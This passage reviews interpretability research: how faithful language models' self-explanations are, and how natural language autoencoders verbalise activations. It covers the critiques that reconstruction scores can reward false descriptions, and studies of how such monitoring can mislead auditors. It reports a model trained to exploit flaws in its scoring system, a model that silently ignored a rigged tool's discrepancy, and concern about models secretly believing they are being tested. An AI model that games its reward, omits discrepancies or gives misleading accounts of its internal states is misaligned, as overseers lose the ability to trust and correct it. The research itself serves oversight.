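Chat models scored as more faithful on the patching test at every size. On the Shapley test, they scored as more faithful at the two smaller sizes but less faithful at the largest. Tests of self-explanations can therefore give conflicting results, as fidelity scores for attributions do.

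A more basic limitation of the patching test is that it never uses the meaning of the explanation. In the Mars example, the professor's note might raise the probability of both "C" and a sentence about carbon dioxide. The two grids would then match, and an explanation that doesn't mention the note would get a high score. Deleting or moving the note is the better test here.

### Are convincing explanations more faithful?

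In a comparison of six models, Yeo and colleagues report that chat models tend to give explanations that are both more plausible and more faithful. This doesn't show whether the more convincing of two explanations from one model is more likely to be faithful, because chat training could improve both qualities on average without linking them in individual cases. Measuring the link would require scoring the same explanations from one model for both qualities. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds a third quality, utility, which is whether an explanation helps users achieve their goals.

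There is better evidence that self-explanations contain some true information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models predicted how another model would behave, with and without seeing its self-explanations. For every model tested, the explanations made the predictions more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which removed 11.0% to 36.5% of the errors. Larger models gave more helpful explanations within the Qwen 3 family, but proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

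Training can also make a model better at predicting itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of their experiments to judge whether a given edit would change the models' own behaviour. The models improved substantially, including on questions with planted hints, which were not in the training data. As with GSAT's fine-tuning, the training produces a different model from the one being audited, though a trained copy might still help explain the original.

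### Turning internal numbers into English

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and rebuilds the input from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use English text as the code. The input is an activation, the list of numbers that a frozen language model computes at one word and one layer. The system consists of two networks, each of which starts as a copy of the frozen model:

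- The verbaliser receives the activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it.
- The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one being studied, reads the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

The copies need initial training before they can do this. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, had the company's model Claude read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these guesses from activations and the reconstructor to produce activations from the guesses.

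The two networks then trained together. The verbaliser earned a higher reward when its description led to a closer reconstruction, while the reconstructor learned to make better use of the descriptions. A penalty kept the verbaliser from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

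If the two errors are 0.15 and 0.5, the FVE is 0.7. The paper's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, written for general readers, also describes the score as the similarity between the original and rebuilt activations. Neither the score nor the reward measures whether the description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't even require the text to be readable.

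The descriptions can nevertheless be informative. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the line break suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead.

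In another case, a user asked the model to do a sum with a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model gave the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated 491 beforehand and relied on that result. A separate method for tracing the model's computation supported this.

Many specific claims in the descriptions are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 is right in 64% of its claims about the theme of the text, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Anyone can check these claims against the text, but claims about what the model is doing with the text are harder to check.

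### Identifying a state without explaining it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstruction score tests the wrong thing. In their example, one clause of a description identifies an activation by the words it responds to, such as "sorry", and a second offers an explanation, that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. If the first clause is enough to rebuild the activation, deleting the second doesn't lower the score. Replacing the second clause with a false one, such as "the model is estimating the reader's social class", changes the score only to the extent that the new words change the reconstruction, so the false clause could score as well as the true one.

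Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. If the verbaliser swapped the words "lesion" and "stamp" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back, every reconstruction score would stay the same, but people reading the descriptions would be misled.

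Zhang and Turner came close to producing such a system. They asked Claude to write false guesses for the initial training of an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. After full training, the autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained on honest guesses. Only 0.7% of its claims about the text were true, compared with 7.6% for the other. One likely reason for the similar FVE is that even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which describes that word, reached 0.67. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) audits 1,517 claims from another autoencoder for the same model and also describes reconstructions that depend on the wording of false statements.

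Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harms reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the trend was noisy and covered only claims about the text. Šekrst and Geld add that false claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones, which would be expected if the score depends on closeness to the text rather than truth.

Šekrst and Geld demand a check that could refute the description and that the verbaliser's training could not have adapted to. They suggest extending the "rabbit" experiment:

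1. Edit the clause that says what the state does, and reconstruct the activation from both versions.
2. If the two reconstructions are the same, mark the clause as unverified, because the score gives it no support.
3. If they differ, add the difference to the model's activation and check whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts.

Failing this test doesn't prove that the clause is false, because the "rabbit" edit worked only about half the time even though the model apparently did plan the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld themselves point out that passing doesn't prove the clause true either, in discussing an experiment where changing "rewarded" to "penalised" altered the model's choice of numbers. The edit may simply act like a new instruction, so the result shows that the state influences the choice but not that the state is a belief about rewards.

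Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat reconstruction as proof. They advise users to read descriptions for recurring themes and to confirm hypotheses by other methods, as they did in their own case studies. The critics reply that this advice fails in the most important cases, such as when an auditor suspects that a model secretly believes it is being tested. Descriptions mentioned tests less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, but a state that only responds to artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern. The critics overstate their case when they say such descriptions can't be verified, since their own test needs only access to the model, though that test provides weak evidence about a belief.

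### What the descriptions leave out

Later experiments support the view that the descriptions are better at identifying than at explaining. Denamganaï gave a language model the description of an activation and asked it to choose the true account of a conversation. The model did well when the alternatives came from other conversations. When the alternatives were copies of the true account with one or two false claims, the description closed only 12% of the gap between the score with a mismatched description and a perfect score for Qwen2.5-7B (96 conversations), and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B (93 conversations). Reading the conversation itself closed more than 90% of the gap.

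Another of his experiments is close to the Mars example. The models answered multiple-choice questions with hints such as a professor's opinion. Sometimes the hint changed the answer, and sometimes the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. Only a run without the hint could show which had happened. A simple classifier using the activations could partly separate the two cases, with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.73 for Qwen on two sets of questions and 0.76 and 0.87 for Gemma. But the descriptions left out information that was in the activations. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and reading them closed at most 8% of the gap.

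Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether these autoencoders help an AI predict which edits will change a model's behaviour. The AI predicted no better with them than it did from the transcript alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but they explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

The autoencoders did better when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. AI agents equipped with an autoencoder could discover what the model had been trained to do without seeing the training data. The task mainly required them to find a concept that the model associated with its odd behaviour, so identifying that concept may have been enough.

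In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing tried to make the descriptions more useful to auditors. They don't address the October criticism, although Mossing also worked on the original paper. One test used 438 wrong answers that Qwen3-8B gave because of a misleading hint and 438 that it also gave without the hint. Another AI read the descriptions and judged which answers the hint had caused. Its performance improved early in the autoencoder's training and then levelled off, and none of the changes to the method helped.

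Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's classifier is evidence against this, though he used different models and hints. On two of Bazzani and Mossing's other tests, one on methods for solving maths problems and one on the period when a book was written, performance fell late in training while reconstruction kept improving. One would expect this if the reconstruction score rewards something other than a useful explanation.

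A short final stage of training also used an AI judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones. This made checkable claims about the text substantially more accurate. The judge could not check claims about the model's inner state, so it neither rewarded nor penalised them.
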